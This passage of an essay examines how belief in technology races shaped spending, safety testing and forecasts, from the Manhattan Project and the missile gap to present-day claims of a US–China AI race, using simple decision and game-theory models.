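# How the Idea of a Technology Race Has Shaped Investment, Safety Work and Forecasts

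## What a technology race is, and the argument for running one

A technology race is a contest in which two or more countries, companies or laboratories each try to be first to build the same new thing. A government that thinks a rival is close to a breakthrough will spend, hire and hurry, whether or not the rival is racing too. Belief in a race helped to launch the American atomic bomb and Moon programmes, and since about 2017 it has shaped how governments and companies talk about artificial intelligence (AI).

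The Moon programme took shape in a little over two weeks. On 12 April 1961 the Soviet cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin became the first person to orbit the Earth. According to American Spacecraft's *Reevaluating NASA's Priorities*, President John F. Kennedy at first balked at the estimated cost of a Moon landing, more than $20 billion, and put off a decision. On 20 April, after the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba, he asked Lyndon Johnson in his *Memorandum for Vice President* (1961) whether any space programme promised "dramatic results in which we could win". He did not ask in the memorandum whether the Soviet Union was trying to land anyone on the Moon. Hugh Dryden answered for the space agency NASA in *Discussion Notes by the Deputy Administrator* that the United States had no chance of being first with a large space laboratory, but some chance with a crewed trip around the Moon. Johnson replied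 on 28 April, in *Evaluation of Space Program* (1961), that a lunar landing by 1966 or 1967 was the first dramatic project in which the United States could beat the Soviet Union.

### Race framing and its neighbours

Race framing means describing a technology's development as a contest that someone will win by arriving first. The description may or may not be accurate, and people often confuse race framing with several other things.

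In an arms race, states build up weapons in response to each other's stockpiles, as Britain and Germany did with battleships before 1914. Anyone could count the ships, as James Lewis of CEPA, a Washington think tank, points out, but nobody agrees on how to measure who leads in AI. An arms race can go on indefinitely, whereas a patent race ends when one competitor wins the legal rights to an invention. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both filed papers for a telephone on 14 February 1876, and Bell got the patent. Hype exaggerates what a technology will do, and it doesn't require a rival. Dean Kamen predicted in 2001 that the Segway scooter would do to the car what the car had done to the horse and buggy, though nobody was racing him to build one. In an investment bubble, investors overpay for assets. During Britain's Railway Mania of the 1840s, they bid up railway shares that later lost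 more than half their value. Claims about a race can feed hype or a bubble, but the rival may be real even if shares are overpriced.

A sprint is a crash programme that takes an unusually large share of a country's or company's resources for a few years. The Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, and the Apollo Moon programme each took about 0.4 per cent of US national income in their peak years. A mistaken race is a sprint against a rival who is far behind or not racing at all. The usual example is the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American officials feared a Soviet lead in long-range missiles that did not exist.

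### The argument in four premises

The case for a sprint rests on four claims:

1. A rival is running.
2. The breakthrough is near.
3. Coming first brings a large and lasting prize.
4. The safety lost by hurrying costs less than losing.

If all four hold, a competitor should spend heavily and hurry. The prize is what a competitor expects to gain by arriving first rather than second, which may be much less than the value of the technology.

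An inequality shows how the claims depend on each other. Suppose hurrying raises the chance of coming first by *p* and the chance of disaster by *r*. Let *V* be the value of the prize, *L* the loss if disaster comes, and *C* the extra money spent. Hurrying is worthwhile when *p* × *V* is greater than *r* × *L* + *C*. Without a rival, *p* is close to zero, so even a large prize does not justify hurrying. If the breakthrough is decades away, *p* is also small for a short sprint, and sustaining the sprint keeps adding to *C*. If whoever comes second catches up within a year or two, *V* shrinks.

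Competitors are most likely to get the danger term wrong. Part of *L* may be a hazard externality, the danger that one competitor's speed creates for others. A competitor that counts only its own losses will hurry more than is good for everyone taken together. The value of *r* depends partly on crowding out, which is the loss of money, time, staff or authority for safety and reliability work because speed has priority.

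*Against racing to AGI* (2025), by the philosophers Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, reconstructs the AI version of the argument in order to attack it. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI at least as capable as the most competent humans at every kind of mental work. Proponents of racing assume that AGI is feasible soon and that another actor is racing towards it or soon will be. They also assume that AGI would give its owner a "decisive strategic advantage", enough superiority to dominate the world, and that a nation's security depends on who holds that advantage. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former researcher at the AI company OpenAI, described the stakes as "the free world's very survival" in a 2024 essay that the paper quotes.

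Many proponents grant that a badly designed AGI might escape human control. Their better reply is that hurrying reduces safety less than it seems to, because researchers working on making AI act as its makers intend (alignment research) need capable systems to study, and may soon need them as research assistants. Slowing the development of those systems would therefore slow safety research too. If that is right, *r* is small. Evidence about how alignment research works could count for or against this argument.

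Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also set out the strategic situation as proponents see it. Each cell gives A's payoff first, then B's. Only the ranking of the numbers matters, not their size.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. If B holds back, A does better by racing (4 against 3). If B races, A still does better by racing (2 against 0). B reasons the same way, so both race and get 2 each, though both could have had 3 if both had held back.

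The case for racing depends on the lone racer's payoff of 4. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the assumptions that make this payoff look so large also make the race more dangerous. If superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) would bring a decisive military advantage, a rival that cares about survival has reason to go to war before it loses, and the leader may lose control of what it builds. If those dangers reduce the lone racer's payoff from 4 to 2, holding back becomes the best reply to a rival who holds back, and racing is best only against a rival who races. Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma. Reliable knowledge of what the other side is doing can then determine whether a side should race, unlike in the prisoner's dilemma, where racing is best whatever the rival does.

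Historical cases can test the premises one at a time. "Whether the rival was really racing" covers the evidence on the rival, and "What coming first was worth" covers the evidence on the prize. Three sections deal with the loss of safety: "Why hurry reduces safety effort", "Reactor safety research and the push for the breeder" and "Deadlines that cut testing and deadlines that did not". "Why forecasts made inside big programmes missed or hit" and "How forecasts of AI progress have scored" deal with how close the goal is. "How race claims raised and directed money" covers the history of the conclusion, to spend heavily, including Japan's Fifth Generation computer project. "The race argument at the frontier AI labs" covers the premises together for the present case.

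### Forecasts, targets and promises

Judging whether a breakthrough was near means looking at what people said beforehand, which may have been a forecast, a target or a promise. A forecast is a statement of what the speaker expects to happen, ideally with a date and a probability. A target is a result that an organisation is trying to achieve by a certain date, whatever it thinks the odds are. A promise is made to win support, and it commits the speaker to deliver.

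The Apollo programme produced a forecast, a target and a promise within a month. The rocket engineer Wernher von Braun told the Vice President (1961) that the country had "an excellent chance" of beating the Soviets to a landing. This was a loose forecast, since "excellent" could mean 60 per cent or 95. On 25 May Kennedy set a target when he proposed landing a man on the Moon before the decade was out. It was also a promise, because he was asking Congress for the money.

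The difference between a forecast, a target and a promise matters when checking whether predictions came true. A manager may sensibly set a target with a one-in-three chance of success to motivate people, so missing it is not evidence of poor foresight. People who make promises gain from sounding confident, so they may sound surer than they are. Statements from the frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models of their time, can be hard to classify. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum quote Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, as saying that human-level AI was "probably three to five years away". This is a forecast that can be checked. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wrote that AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields could come "as early as 2026". This gives only the earliest date, so a later arrival would not prove the statement wrong.

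### Safety work and reliability work

Safety work and reliability work both involve research, testing and design. Safety work is meant to prevent harm from a technology, while reliability work is meant to make the technology do its job consistently. A reactor that shuts itself down whenever a gauge reading changes slightly may be safe, but it is not a reliable source of power. An AI system is reliable but unsafe if it carries out every order, including harmful ones.

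Often the same test serves both purposes. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (Scharre, 2021) gives the example of the V-22 Osprey, an American military aircraft with tilting rotors that can lose lift in an airflow condition called a vortex ring state. The programme had planned 103 tests of this condition but, under schedule pressure, ran 33. In April 2000 the condition caused a crash that killed 19 service members. The distinction still matters for tracing investment, because a competitor in a hurry has its own reasons to pay for reliability, which customers and generals want, but weaker reasons to pay for preventing harm to others.

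### How common the framing is in writing on AI

Race framing is prominent in writing on AI, but it is not especially common. *Mainframes* (2020), from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, examined more than 4,000 English-language articles published from 2012 to 2019 by the news agency Reuters, the defence site Defense One and the journal Foreign Affairs. It looked for passages that described AI development as a race between two or more actors, including those that used the terms "arms race", "Sputnik moment" or "battle for talent". The number of articles with such passages grew over the period, but their share of all AI articles peaked in 2015. Most uses of the frame were meant to explain the state of the world. Americans who used it to press for change came most often from the technology industry, the Senate and the Department of Defense.

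A follow-up, *Contending Frames* (Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues, 2021), covered 7.9 million articles from 325 news sources. It found 125,567 that mentioned AI between 2012 and 2020. Among these were 1,702 uses of the competition frame, more than of any of the three other frames it tracked: killer robots, a world without work and an economic gold rush. Still, the competition frame appeared in only 1.3 per cent of AI articles in 2020, and more than 95 per cent of articles used none of the four. The largest source of competition language was PR Newswire, which distributes press releases. The search relied on set words appearing close to a mention of AI, so it will have missed subtler versions.

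Both counts end before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and the most visible change since then is in who uses the language. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI. Senator Ted Cruz wanted the United States to "outrace them in innovation, not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites his line as typical of how officials use the race to argue for light rules. President Trump's version, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", is quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026).

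### Whether military AI competition is an arms race

Paul Scharre, a defence analyst at the Center for a New American Security, argues that the United States and China are not in an AI arms race. He uses a 1979 definition by the political scientist Michael Wallace, which requires two or more nations with roughly comparable capabilities and abnormal growth in military spending, driven by their rivalry and not by domestic causes. Wallace put normal growth at 4 to 5 per cent a year after inflation, and arms-race growth at above 10 per cent, sometimes 20 to 25. The United States and China arguably meet the tests of rivalry and comparability, but not the test of spending. One estimate put US defence research on AI at $5 billion in fiscal year 2020, about 0.7 per cent of a defence budget of more than $700 billion. AI is also a general-purpose technology, closer to electricity than to a missile.

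The 0.7 per cent is a share of spending, though, and Wallace's test is about growth in spending. The Pentagon's AI budget request rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, which evidently uses a narrower count. That is about 31 per cent a year before inflation, which would easily meet the test for an arms race if AI were the whole budget. But the test applies to total military spending, and even doubling a $5 billion item would have raised the 2020 total by less than 1 per cent. So the argument holds for an arms race, but it leaves open whether there is a technology race, since most AI money is private and most of it does not go into weapons.

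Scharre still considers the competition harmful. Armed forces that believe they are in a race may field systems before testing them properly, so Scharre advises governments to stop claiming that an arms race exists. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, also distinguish the risks of race rhetoric from those of an actual race.

### What past cases can and cannot show

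Any collection of past races is a skewed sample. Crashes and false alarms lead to inquiries and memoirs, while a hurried programme that worked without incident leaves far fewer records. A collection of mistaken races also omits cases where a country underestimated its rival, as when the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, years before American intelligence expected it. Past cases can show that a premise has failed before, and how, but they can't be used to calculate how often it fails.

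Claims that a sprint was a waste, or that it brought a weapon into the world ten years early, are harder to test because they depend on what would have happened without the sprint, and nobody can rerun the 1940s. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Some of those works acknowledge this problem, noting that there was only one atomic age and that the record of it may be biased.

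The nuclear comparison also fits AI only in part. Governments controlled the bomb from early on, whereas private companies lead in AI. Inspectors can look for uranium, but software is easy to copy and hard to detect. Hatz argues that the comparison can still be useful, because we can also learn from a policy that worked for nuclear weapons but would fail for AI. How well a past case applies to AI depends on which premise it is used to test. When officials misread a rival, or managers cut a test programme to meet a deadline, their behaviour had little to do with the particular technology. The bomb is a weaker guide to how much the winner of an AI race would gain, because the first nuclear power's gains depended heavily on the nature of nuclear weapons.

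## Whether the rival was really racing

Germany had chosen not to race for the atomic bomb in the early 1940s, though American leaders believed they were racing it. In the late 1950s they believed they were racing the Soviet Union to deploy long-range missiles, but the Soviet Union was deploying them much more slowly than most American agencies thought. Both cases are well documented, so we can trace what people believed, when they got better information and what they did about it.

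### The German bomb

The American effort is often traced to *Letter from Albert Einstein to U.S. President Roosevelt* (Einstein, 1939), dated 2 August 1939. Einstein warned that physicists might soon set off a nuclear chain reaction in uranium, in which each splitting atom splits others. This might lead to extremely powerful bombs, though he thought that much less certain. He offered two pieces of evidence about Germany. It had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had seized, and the son of a senior German official worked at the Berlin institute where scientists were repeating American uranium experiments. Einstein asked only for a go-between for the government and the physicists, a supply of ore, and help paying for laboratory work, not for a crash programme.

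The physicists had better reasons for worry than the letter gave. Scientists in Germany had been the first to split uranium, in 1938, and many people believed that Germany might be as much as two years ahead, according to the Nuclear Museum. The German army started a uranium project in 1939, and until the end of 1941 there was something like a race. The historian Mark Walker shows in *Heisenberg, Goudsmit and the German Atomic Bomb* (1990) that the project's scientists had by then established that a reactor was feasible, at almost exactly the same time as the Americans and the British.

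The German army's weapons office, Army Ordnance, then received a 150-page report, probably by its own project scientists, urging it to move to an industrial scale. It refused, because the war was going badly, other weapons needed the same resources and some critical materials were scarce. The date of the refusal is disputed. The Max Planck Society's *German nuclear scientists express doubts about the feasibility of an atomic bomb* places it in June 1942, when the physicist Werner Heisenberg voiced his doubts at a meeting with the armaments minister, Albert Speer. Walker puts it more than half a year earlier, and argues that Heisenberg later credited the June meeting with the decision because he had played a large part in it. Roosevelt approved the American programme in October 1941, so on either date Germany decided against a large effort at about the time the United States was starting one.

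German physicists carried on, but in *When bad history meets bad journalism*, the historian Alex Wellerstein (2015) describes their work as a side project, mostly aimed at building a reactor. They never built large plants to enrich uranium, and their reactor never sustained a chain reaction.

The Americans took about three years to find this out. They learned it mainly from Alsos, a small army mission of soldiers and scientists that followed the Allied advance through Europe. Vincent Houghton (2013), in *The Principal Uncertainty*, describes how the mission reached Strasbourg on 25 November 1944 and found several German physicists hiding in a hospital, dressed as medical staff. The physicists revealed very little, but the mission learned a lot from their letters and memos, which were mostly ordinary gossip between colleagues. In August 1944 the Germans had only recently begun work on a reactor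 and were still some way from the self-sustaining reaction that the Americans had achieved in December 1942. Samuel Goudsmit, the mission's chief scientist, judged that they had got about as far as the Americans in 1940. Vannevar Bush, who ran American wartime research, told General Eisenhower's chief of staff that there was no need to risk extra casualties by hurrying the invasion of Germany.

Someone on the Allied side may have known sooner. In a 1986 book, Arnold Kramish wrote that Paul Rosbaud, a spy for British intelligence, reported during the war that Germany had given up on a bomb. The conference abstract *Did the Allies Know in 1942 About Nazi Germany's Poor Prospects* concedes that the evidence is thin. If the story is true, the Allies had the most valuable fact about the race before most of the money had been spent, but it did not reach the people who needed it.

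### Why the work went on

In *Rotblat Account*, the Polish-born physicist Joseph Rotblat describes coming to Los Alamos, the Manhattan Project's bomb laboratory in New Mexico, to help build a deterrent against a German bomb. In March 1944 he heard General Leslie Groves, the project's director, remark over dinner that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Late that year it became evident that the Germans had abandoned their bomb, so he asked to leave. Security officers produced a dossier accusing him of spying, which he refuted. They forbade him to discuss his reasons for leaving, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

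Rotblat asked other scientists why they had stayed, both before he left the project and long afterwards. The most common answer was curiosity about whether the calculations were right. Some thought that the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Others agreed that the work should stop but feared for their careers. Most, he believed, were content to let someone else decide how to use their work. This is one man's impression, published forty years later, and he had a cause to argue. Still, only the answer about Japan gives a new military reason for finishing the bomb, and that reason doesn't involve a race.

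The intelligence mission also continued after it had settled whether Germany was racing to build a bomb. Its day-to-day manager and Goudsmit had both expected it to close at that point, but Houghton recounts that it got more staff and equipment in early 1945 and turned to keeping German uranium, laboratories and physicists out of Soviet hands. After Hiroshima, according to Wellerstein, the Manhattan Project's publicists heavily emphasized the race with Germany because it made good drama and seemed to justify the project. The project's leaders had by then known for months that there had been no such race.

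### The missile gap

An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) could carry a nuclear warhead from the Soviet Union to the United States in about half an hour. The Soviet Union tested one successfully in August 1957 and launched the first satellite, Sputnik, that October. If the Soviet Union built hundreds of missiles before the United States had many, it might be able to destroy most American bombers on the ground. By the summer of 1958, secret American forecasts predicted that several hundred Soviet ICBMs would be in place by 1960 or 1961.

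The declassified estimates show how the number fell. Each row gives a forecast or count of Soviet ICBMs ready to fire in mid-1961, except the last, which is for September 1961.

| When the estimate was made | Lowest view | Main estimate | Highest view |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 1960 | about 140 (Army, Navy) | 140–200 | towards 200 (Air Force, State Department, Joint Staff) |
| Later in 1960 | 50 (Army, Navy) | 150 (CIA) | 200 (Air Force) |
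| June 1961 | "a few" | 50–100 | 125 |
| September 1961 | – | 10–25 | about 50 (Air Force) |

The February 1960 figures come from the United States Intelligence Board's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964* (1960). The later 1960 figures come from the CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961).

The Board had few sightings of missiles to go on. It based its forecast partly on a calculation of how many missiles Soviet planners would need to attack American bases, using American assumptions about what those planners wanted. Even so, it saw "no indication" of a crash programme, which it estimated would put 400 to 500 missiles on launchers by mid-1961. Only the Air Force's intelligence chief disagreed. He believed that the Soviet leaders wanted "decisive military superiority", and he forecast 880 missiles on launchers by mid-1964.

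The Army and Navy consistently gave lower estimates of the Soviet ICBM force. In April 1960 a working group chaired by an Army intelligence officer reported that the test range at Tyuratam was the only operational ICBM site it could identify. British analysts, who had much the same raw intelligence as the Americans, also produced more accurate estimates. The evidence was thin, but analysts who started from different assumptions could use it to support a much lower number.

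In September 1961 new information led to a "sharp downward revision" in the estimate of Soviet ICBM launchers, to between 10 and 25, according to *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961). Many accounts instead give the number as four, which comes from Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on nuclear war plans at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the Air Force. In his 2017 memoir, *The Doomsday Machine*, he wrote that the 1961 estimate had found exactly four Soviet ICBMs, all at one site, against about forty American ones. Four may well be the right count of missiles at operational sites, but it isn't the official estimate in the declassified text. The analysts' low figure allowed for a few launchers at the test range and perhaps one other complex, and their high figure allowed for sites they had missed. On either number, the United States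 was ahead or about level, and the forecasts of 1960 were several times too high.

The analysts also explained that the force was so small because the first Soviet ICBM, though it worked well, was too cumbersome to deploy in large numbers. So in about 1958 the Soviet leaders had apparently decided to build only a few and press on with a smaller model. They had also built 250 to 300 launchers for shorter-range missiles, most aimed at Europe. The Soviet Union was therefore arming fast, but not for the surprise attack on American bases that Ellsberg and his colleagues feared.

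Several people benefited from the high estimates of Soviet missiles. General Thomas Power of Strategic Air Command, which ran the Air Force's nuclear bombers and missiles, pressed for about 10,000 Minuteman ICBMs, ten times as many as the United States eventually built, according to the military writer John D. Gresham. The armed services in general used the scare to push up the Pentagon budget, according to the website Weapons and Warfare. The Army and Navy competed with the Air Force for that budget, so they also had an interest in their own, lower estimates. John F. Kennedy took up the phrase "missile gap" in August 1958, as he prepared to run for re-election to the Senate. Senator Stuart Symington, a former Air Force secretary, had leaked him the Air Force's figures, according to the encyclopedia article *Missile gap*. The high estimates also helped the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev,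 who boasted of missiles he did not have.

A CIA official drafting the agency's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* in 1968 maintained that the official estimates had contributed to the crisis but had not caused it. The agency had an interest in saying so, but public predictions were more alarming than the secret estimates. In 1959 the columnist Joseph Alsop told his readers to expect as many as 1,500 Soviet missiles by 1963, more than three times the figure that the Intelligence Board settled on a few months later.

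### Smaller cases, and the opposite mistake

The earlier bomber gap followed a similar course. In 1957 American intelligence expected the Soviet Union to have 400 to 600 heavy bombers and tankers by 1960. A year later it expected 100 to 200, according to a White House memo by the President's son, *Memorandum From John Eisenhower to Goodpaster*. The United States Intelligence Board later put the mid-1960 force at 135 heavy bombers. The estimate was corrected fairly quickly, but the United States had already built up its own bomber fleet to more than 2,500 between 1954 and 1957.

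In the 1970s the Soviet Union misread its rival. President Richard Nixon had announced the end of the American biological weapons programme in November 1969, and the United States had destroyed its stocks. But Soviet leaders believed that the Americans were ahead in genetics and would cheat on the 1972 treaty banning such weapons. Partly for that reason, they broke the treaty themselves and built the largest biological weapons programme in history. Fear of the United States was probably not their only motive, since by then the programme also had powerful backers in the armed forces and industry. The case shows that a country cannot end a race just by stopping, because its rival also has to believe that it has stopped.

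American intelligence made the reverse mistake about the first Soviet atomic bomb. The consensus was that the Soviet Union could not have one before 1953, but it tested one in August 1949. Houghton blames the dismantling of the wartime intelligence system. Officials assumed they had years to rebuild it, and analysts guessed at Soviet progress from the American and German experience instead of from Soviet evidence. Because their guesses were reassuring, nobody hurried to improve the system. The Americans later made the same mistake about missiles. According to the CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development*, estimates in the 1960s tended to understate the Soviet build-up that followed the earlier overestimates.

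In each case analysts knew little about the rival and relied on an assumption about German scientific brilliance, Soviet ambition or Soviet backwardness. Whether they overestimated or underestimated the rival depended on that assumption, so there is no general rule that fears of a rival are exaggerated.

### Did the sprints do harm?

Haydn Belfield, who studies catastrophic risks, argues that the main effect of mistaken sprints was to bring dangerous weapons into the world sooner. *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'*, a version of his argument in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, says that the Manhattan Project was not needed to deter Hitler and did not deter him, but that it hastened nuclear weapons and gave Soviet spies something to steal. The missile sprint likewise hastened a world in which a president has minutes to respond to a warning of attack. Ellsberg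 came to see his part in that sprint as the greatest mistake of his life.

The argument is more convincing for the bomb than for the missile. Congress probably wouldn't have spent so heavily on an unproven weapon in peacetime, so without the war the bomb might have come years later, though how many years is guesswork. By contrast, American engineers were already test-firing an ICBM in June 1957, two months before the successful Soviet test and well before anyone spoke of a missile gap. Fear of a missile gap therefore can't have started the American missile program, though it may have led to a larger force sooner.

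A more basic objection is that all this relies on hindsight. In 1942 nobody in Washington knew what Army Ordnance had decided in Berlin, and even a small chance of a Nazi monopoly on the atomic bomb might justify a very large effort. Rotblat himself stayed on for a time after he began to doubt that Germany could win, because he "could not be sure that the Germans would not find a shortcut", he said in an interview quoted in *Joseph Rotblat*.

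In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Belfield accepts most of this, granting that the scientists were "surely right" to back the sprint in 1942 on what they knew, and that not every sprint is a mistake. The remaining questions are why nobody investigated the rival more closely at the beginning, and why good news about the rival changed so little when it came.

### A rule for sprinting, checking and stopping

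Rewriting the earlier inequality for hurrying in terms of the chance that the rival is racing shows when the news should have mattered. Let *q* be that chance, *A* the loss that hurrying would avert if the rival is racing, and *K* the combined financial cost and danger of hurrying. Hurrying is worthwhile when *q* × *A* is greater than *K*.

To illustrate the rule with invented numbers, suppose *A* is 200 and *K* is 10, of which 4 is money and 6 is the danger of bringing the weapon into the world. The sprint breaks even when *q* is 5 per cent. Someone who in 1942 put the chance of a German crash programme at 30 per cent would expect sprinting to avert a loss of 60, which is more than *K*, and so should sprint. The hindsight objection is therefore right that the sprint could be justified even if a German bomb was unlikely.

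Now suppose the mission to Strasbourg finds papers showing a small laboratory project. If Germany were sprinting, such papers could still turn up, perhaps because the real work was hidden elsewhere, but only 2 per cent of the time. If Germany were not sprinting, they would turn up 80 per cent of the time. In 1,000 imagined cases, 300 have a German sprint, and 6 of those produce the papers. The other 700 have no sprint, and 560 of those produce them. After finding the papers, the Americans should put the chance of a German sprint at 6 in 566, or about 1 per cent.

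By then they have spent three-quarters of the money, which they can't get back. Only the remaining cost counts.

| | Chance that the rival is running | Expected loss averted | Cost still to come | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1942 | 30% | 60 | 10 | Sprint |
| Late 1944 | 1% | 2 | 7 | Stop |
| Late 1944, counting only money | 1% | 2 | 1 | Finish |

The last row may help to explain why sprints are so hard to stop. Near the end little money remains to be spent, so finishing looks like a bargain even against a very unlikely rival. The danger has not shrunk at all, because nobody has yet built the weapon. A project that leaves the danger out of its accounts will nearly always find a reason to finish. (Using the bomb against Japan would need a line of its own, with its own benefits and costs.)

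The same numbers can be used to estimate the value of checking first. Sprinting in 1942 without checking is worth 60 minus 10, or 50. If the Americans could learn the truth at once, they would sprint only in the 30 per cent of cases where they needed to, for an expected gain of 0.3 × (200 − 10), or 57. The information is therefore worth up to 7, while the sprint itself costs 10. But if waiting for the information halved the loss that the sprint could avert, the gain would drop to 0.3 × (100 − 10), or 27, and they would do better to start straight away. They should then check while they work, having decided beforehand what finding would end the work. The Americans did start and later check, but they had no agreement to stop. Alsos, which did the checking, had seven operations officers and thirty-three scientists at the end of August 1944, a tiny outlay beside the Manhattan Project.

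The rule's weak spot is *A*, the loss from a rival's victory. If that loss is 1,000 instead of 200, a 1 per cent chance is enough to keep going even after Strasbourg. People who think a rival's victory would be the end of everything can therefore justify a sprint on almost no evidence. But if the sprint also carries some chance of a comparable catastrophe, its cost, *K*, grows too, and the answer again depends on the evidence about the rival.

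### Whether China is sprinting for general AI

In AI, the rival is usually China, and the evidence for 2025 and 2026 on whether China is racing can be read two ways. Most of that evidence appears in an article in Transformer, which argues that the race is overstated.

On one reading, China is not running a crash programme for AGI. The AI+ Initiative, China's most comprehensive national plan for AI, does not mention AGI or superintelligence. It aims to spread AI applications through industry to help the economy and cope with an ageing population. China's top economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet, technologies that countries adopt widely rather than win. The government has made no concerted move to centralise control of the country's computing power, though a state-led AGI effort on the American model would need this. Several leading Chinese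 scientists also doubt that ever larger language models lead to AGI, and think AGI will need a body in the physical world.

The other reading is that China is racing. Its Five-Year Plan of March 2026 commits it to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", and the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have all said that they are pursuing AGI. China also has fewer advanced chips than the United States, so its modest official tone may reflect that shortage more than a lack of ambition. Governments have also hidden programmes before, as the Soviet Union did with biological weapons.

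The plan's wording is weak evidence either way. The Chinese term for AGI translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", and "explore" is a cautious verb. The lack of centralised computing is better evidence against a sprint to AGI. Wellerstein dismisses stories of a secret Nazi bomb because big programmes leave big traces, and an AGI sprint would need enormous numbers of chips and a great deal of electricity, which are hard to conceal. But this is evidence only against a sprint run by the state, since American companies are plainly racing even though their government hasn't centralised computing power either.

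Money is the best measure for companies, but the comparison in Transformer is suggestive but rough. Zhipu had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. This compares one Chinese start-up with one American investor and leaves out whatever Alibaba and other large firms spend from their own revenue. Even so, American firms together were spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres, and nobody has produced evidence of anything close to that in China.

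A Chinese government crash programme for AGI looks unlikely on the public evidence, though several Chinese companies are trying to build AGI with less money and fewer chips than their American rivals. American companies that want government contracts or lighter rules have reason to present these companies' efforts as a government programme. A crash programme would look much more likely if Beijing began to pool the country's advanced chips, or if China's best researchers stopped publishing.

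## What coming first was worth

Even when a rival is racing, hurrying makes sense only if coming first is worth much more than coming second. "First" can mean the first to demonstrate a technology, the first to put it into regular use, or the first to make it dependable enough for customers or armed forces to plan around. Years can separate these events. The British company de Havilland flew the first jet airliner in 1949 and put it into passenger service in 1952, but took until 1958 to produce a jet that could stay in service.

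### The atomic monopoly

The United States was the only country with an atomic bomb for four years and six weeks, from its first test on 16 July 1945 to the first Soviet test on 29 August 1949. Some of the people closest to the project had expected the monopoly to last much longer. According to the historian Michael Gordin in *How Long Until Armageddon?*, General Groves told the Senate in November 1945 that a secret Soviet effort would probably take 15 to 20 years. In 1946, the physicists Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz estimated about five years.

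Groves was confident for reasons he could not share. He knew that an American-led trust controlled 97 per cent of the world's known uranium, and he doubted that the war-ravaged Soviet economy could build the plants. He was right that uranium and industry would be the main Soviet obstacles, but he underestimated the hardship Stalin would impose to overcome them. Gordin finds that people with more access to secret information tended to expect the Soviet bomb to take longer. Those who knew best how hard the bomb had been to build were likely to overrate their own lead.

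For most of those four years, the United States had few atomic bombs and little ability to deliver them. *The Soviet Union versus the United States*, a book chapter on the period, puts the American stockpile at 2 bombs in 1945, 9 in 1946, 13 in 1947, 50 in 1948 and 170 in 1949. Until mid-1948 only about 30 to 35 aircraft could carry them, and a crew of 39 needed nearly two days to assemble one bomb. When General Curtis LeMay took over Strategic Air Command late that year, he ordered a simulated attack, and no crew hit its target. President Truman learned the true size of the stockpile in 1947, and someone who was there recalled that he "looked grim and gray", according to American Diplomacy's *The Sandia Pioneers* (2002). So the United States was first to demonstrate and use the bomb in 1945, but its commanders could not rely on their nuclear force until about the time the monopoly ended,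 and perhaps not even then.

The monopoly was of little use for extracting concessions. At a reception in September 1945, the Secretary of State, James Byrnes, told the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, that if he didn't stop stalling, Byrnes would pull an atomic bomb out of his hip pocket. Molotov answered with jokes of his own, which American Foreign Relations' *Nuclear Strategy and Diplomacy* interprets as a signal that the threat would win nothing. In June 1948, more than a year before it had a bomb, the Soviet Union cut the land routes to the western sectors of Berlin.

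Having the atomic bomb first may have helped the United States by making Soviet leaders somewhat more cautious. American planners thought the Soviet army could overrun continental Europe in about six months, yet during the Berlin blockade Soviet forces left the air corridors open and didn't jam the radars that guided the airlift. Soviet officials even kept helping to manage the flights. Stalin lifted the blockade in 1949 without having stopped the creation of a West German state, which had alarmed him. *The Soviet Union versus the United States* attributes this restraint partly to fear of American bombs, but concedes that there is little direct evidence that Soviet leaders considered a nuclear response when they planned the blockade. The Soviet Union also had other reasons to avoid a new war, having lost more than twenty million people in the last one.

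The American lead also prompted the Soviet effort that ended it. The Soviet project had been small during the war, but after Hiroshima, Stalin told his scientists that a Soviet bomb would "remove the great danger from us" and ordered a crash programme.

All this suggests that the United States gained only modestly from coming first, but coming second would have meant a Soviet monopoly. Preventing that may well have been worth more to the United States than anything it did with its own monopoly. It is less clear that the United States had to rush to prevent it. The Soviet Union put few resources into the bomb until an American one had exploded, so a slower American project might still have finished first. Any effect the bombs had on ending the war with Japan depended on having them in August 1945, not on having them before the Soviet Union.

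### The first jet airliner

De Havilland began designing the Comet in 1946 and flew a prototype on 27 July 1949, two weeks before the rival Avro Jetliner, which never reached production. On 2 May 1952 the British airline BOAC used a Comet to open the world's first jet passenger service. Boeing's 707 entered service almost six and a half years later, in October 1958. But Boeing built about a thousand aircraft of the 707 family, while de Havilland built 114 Comets.

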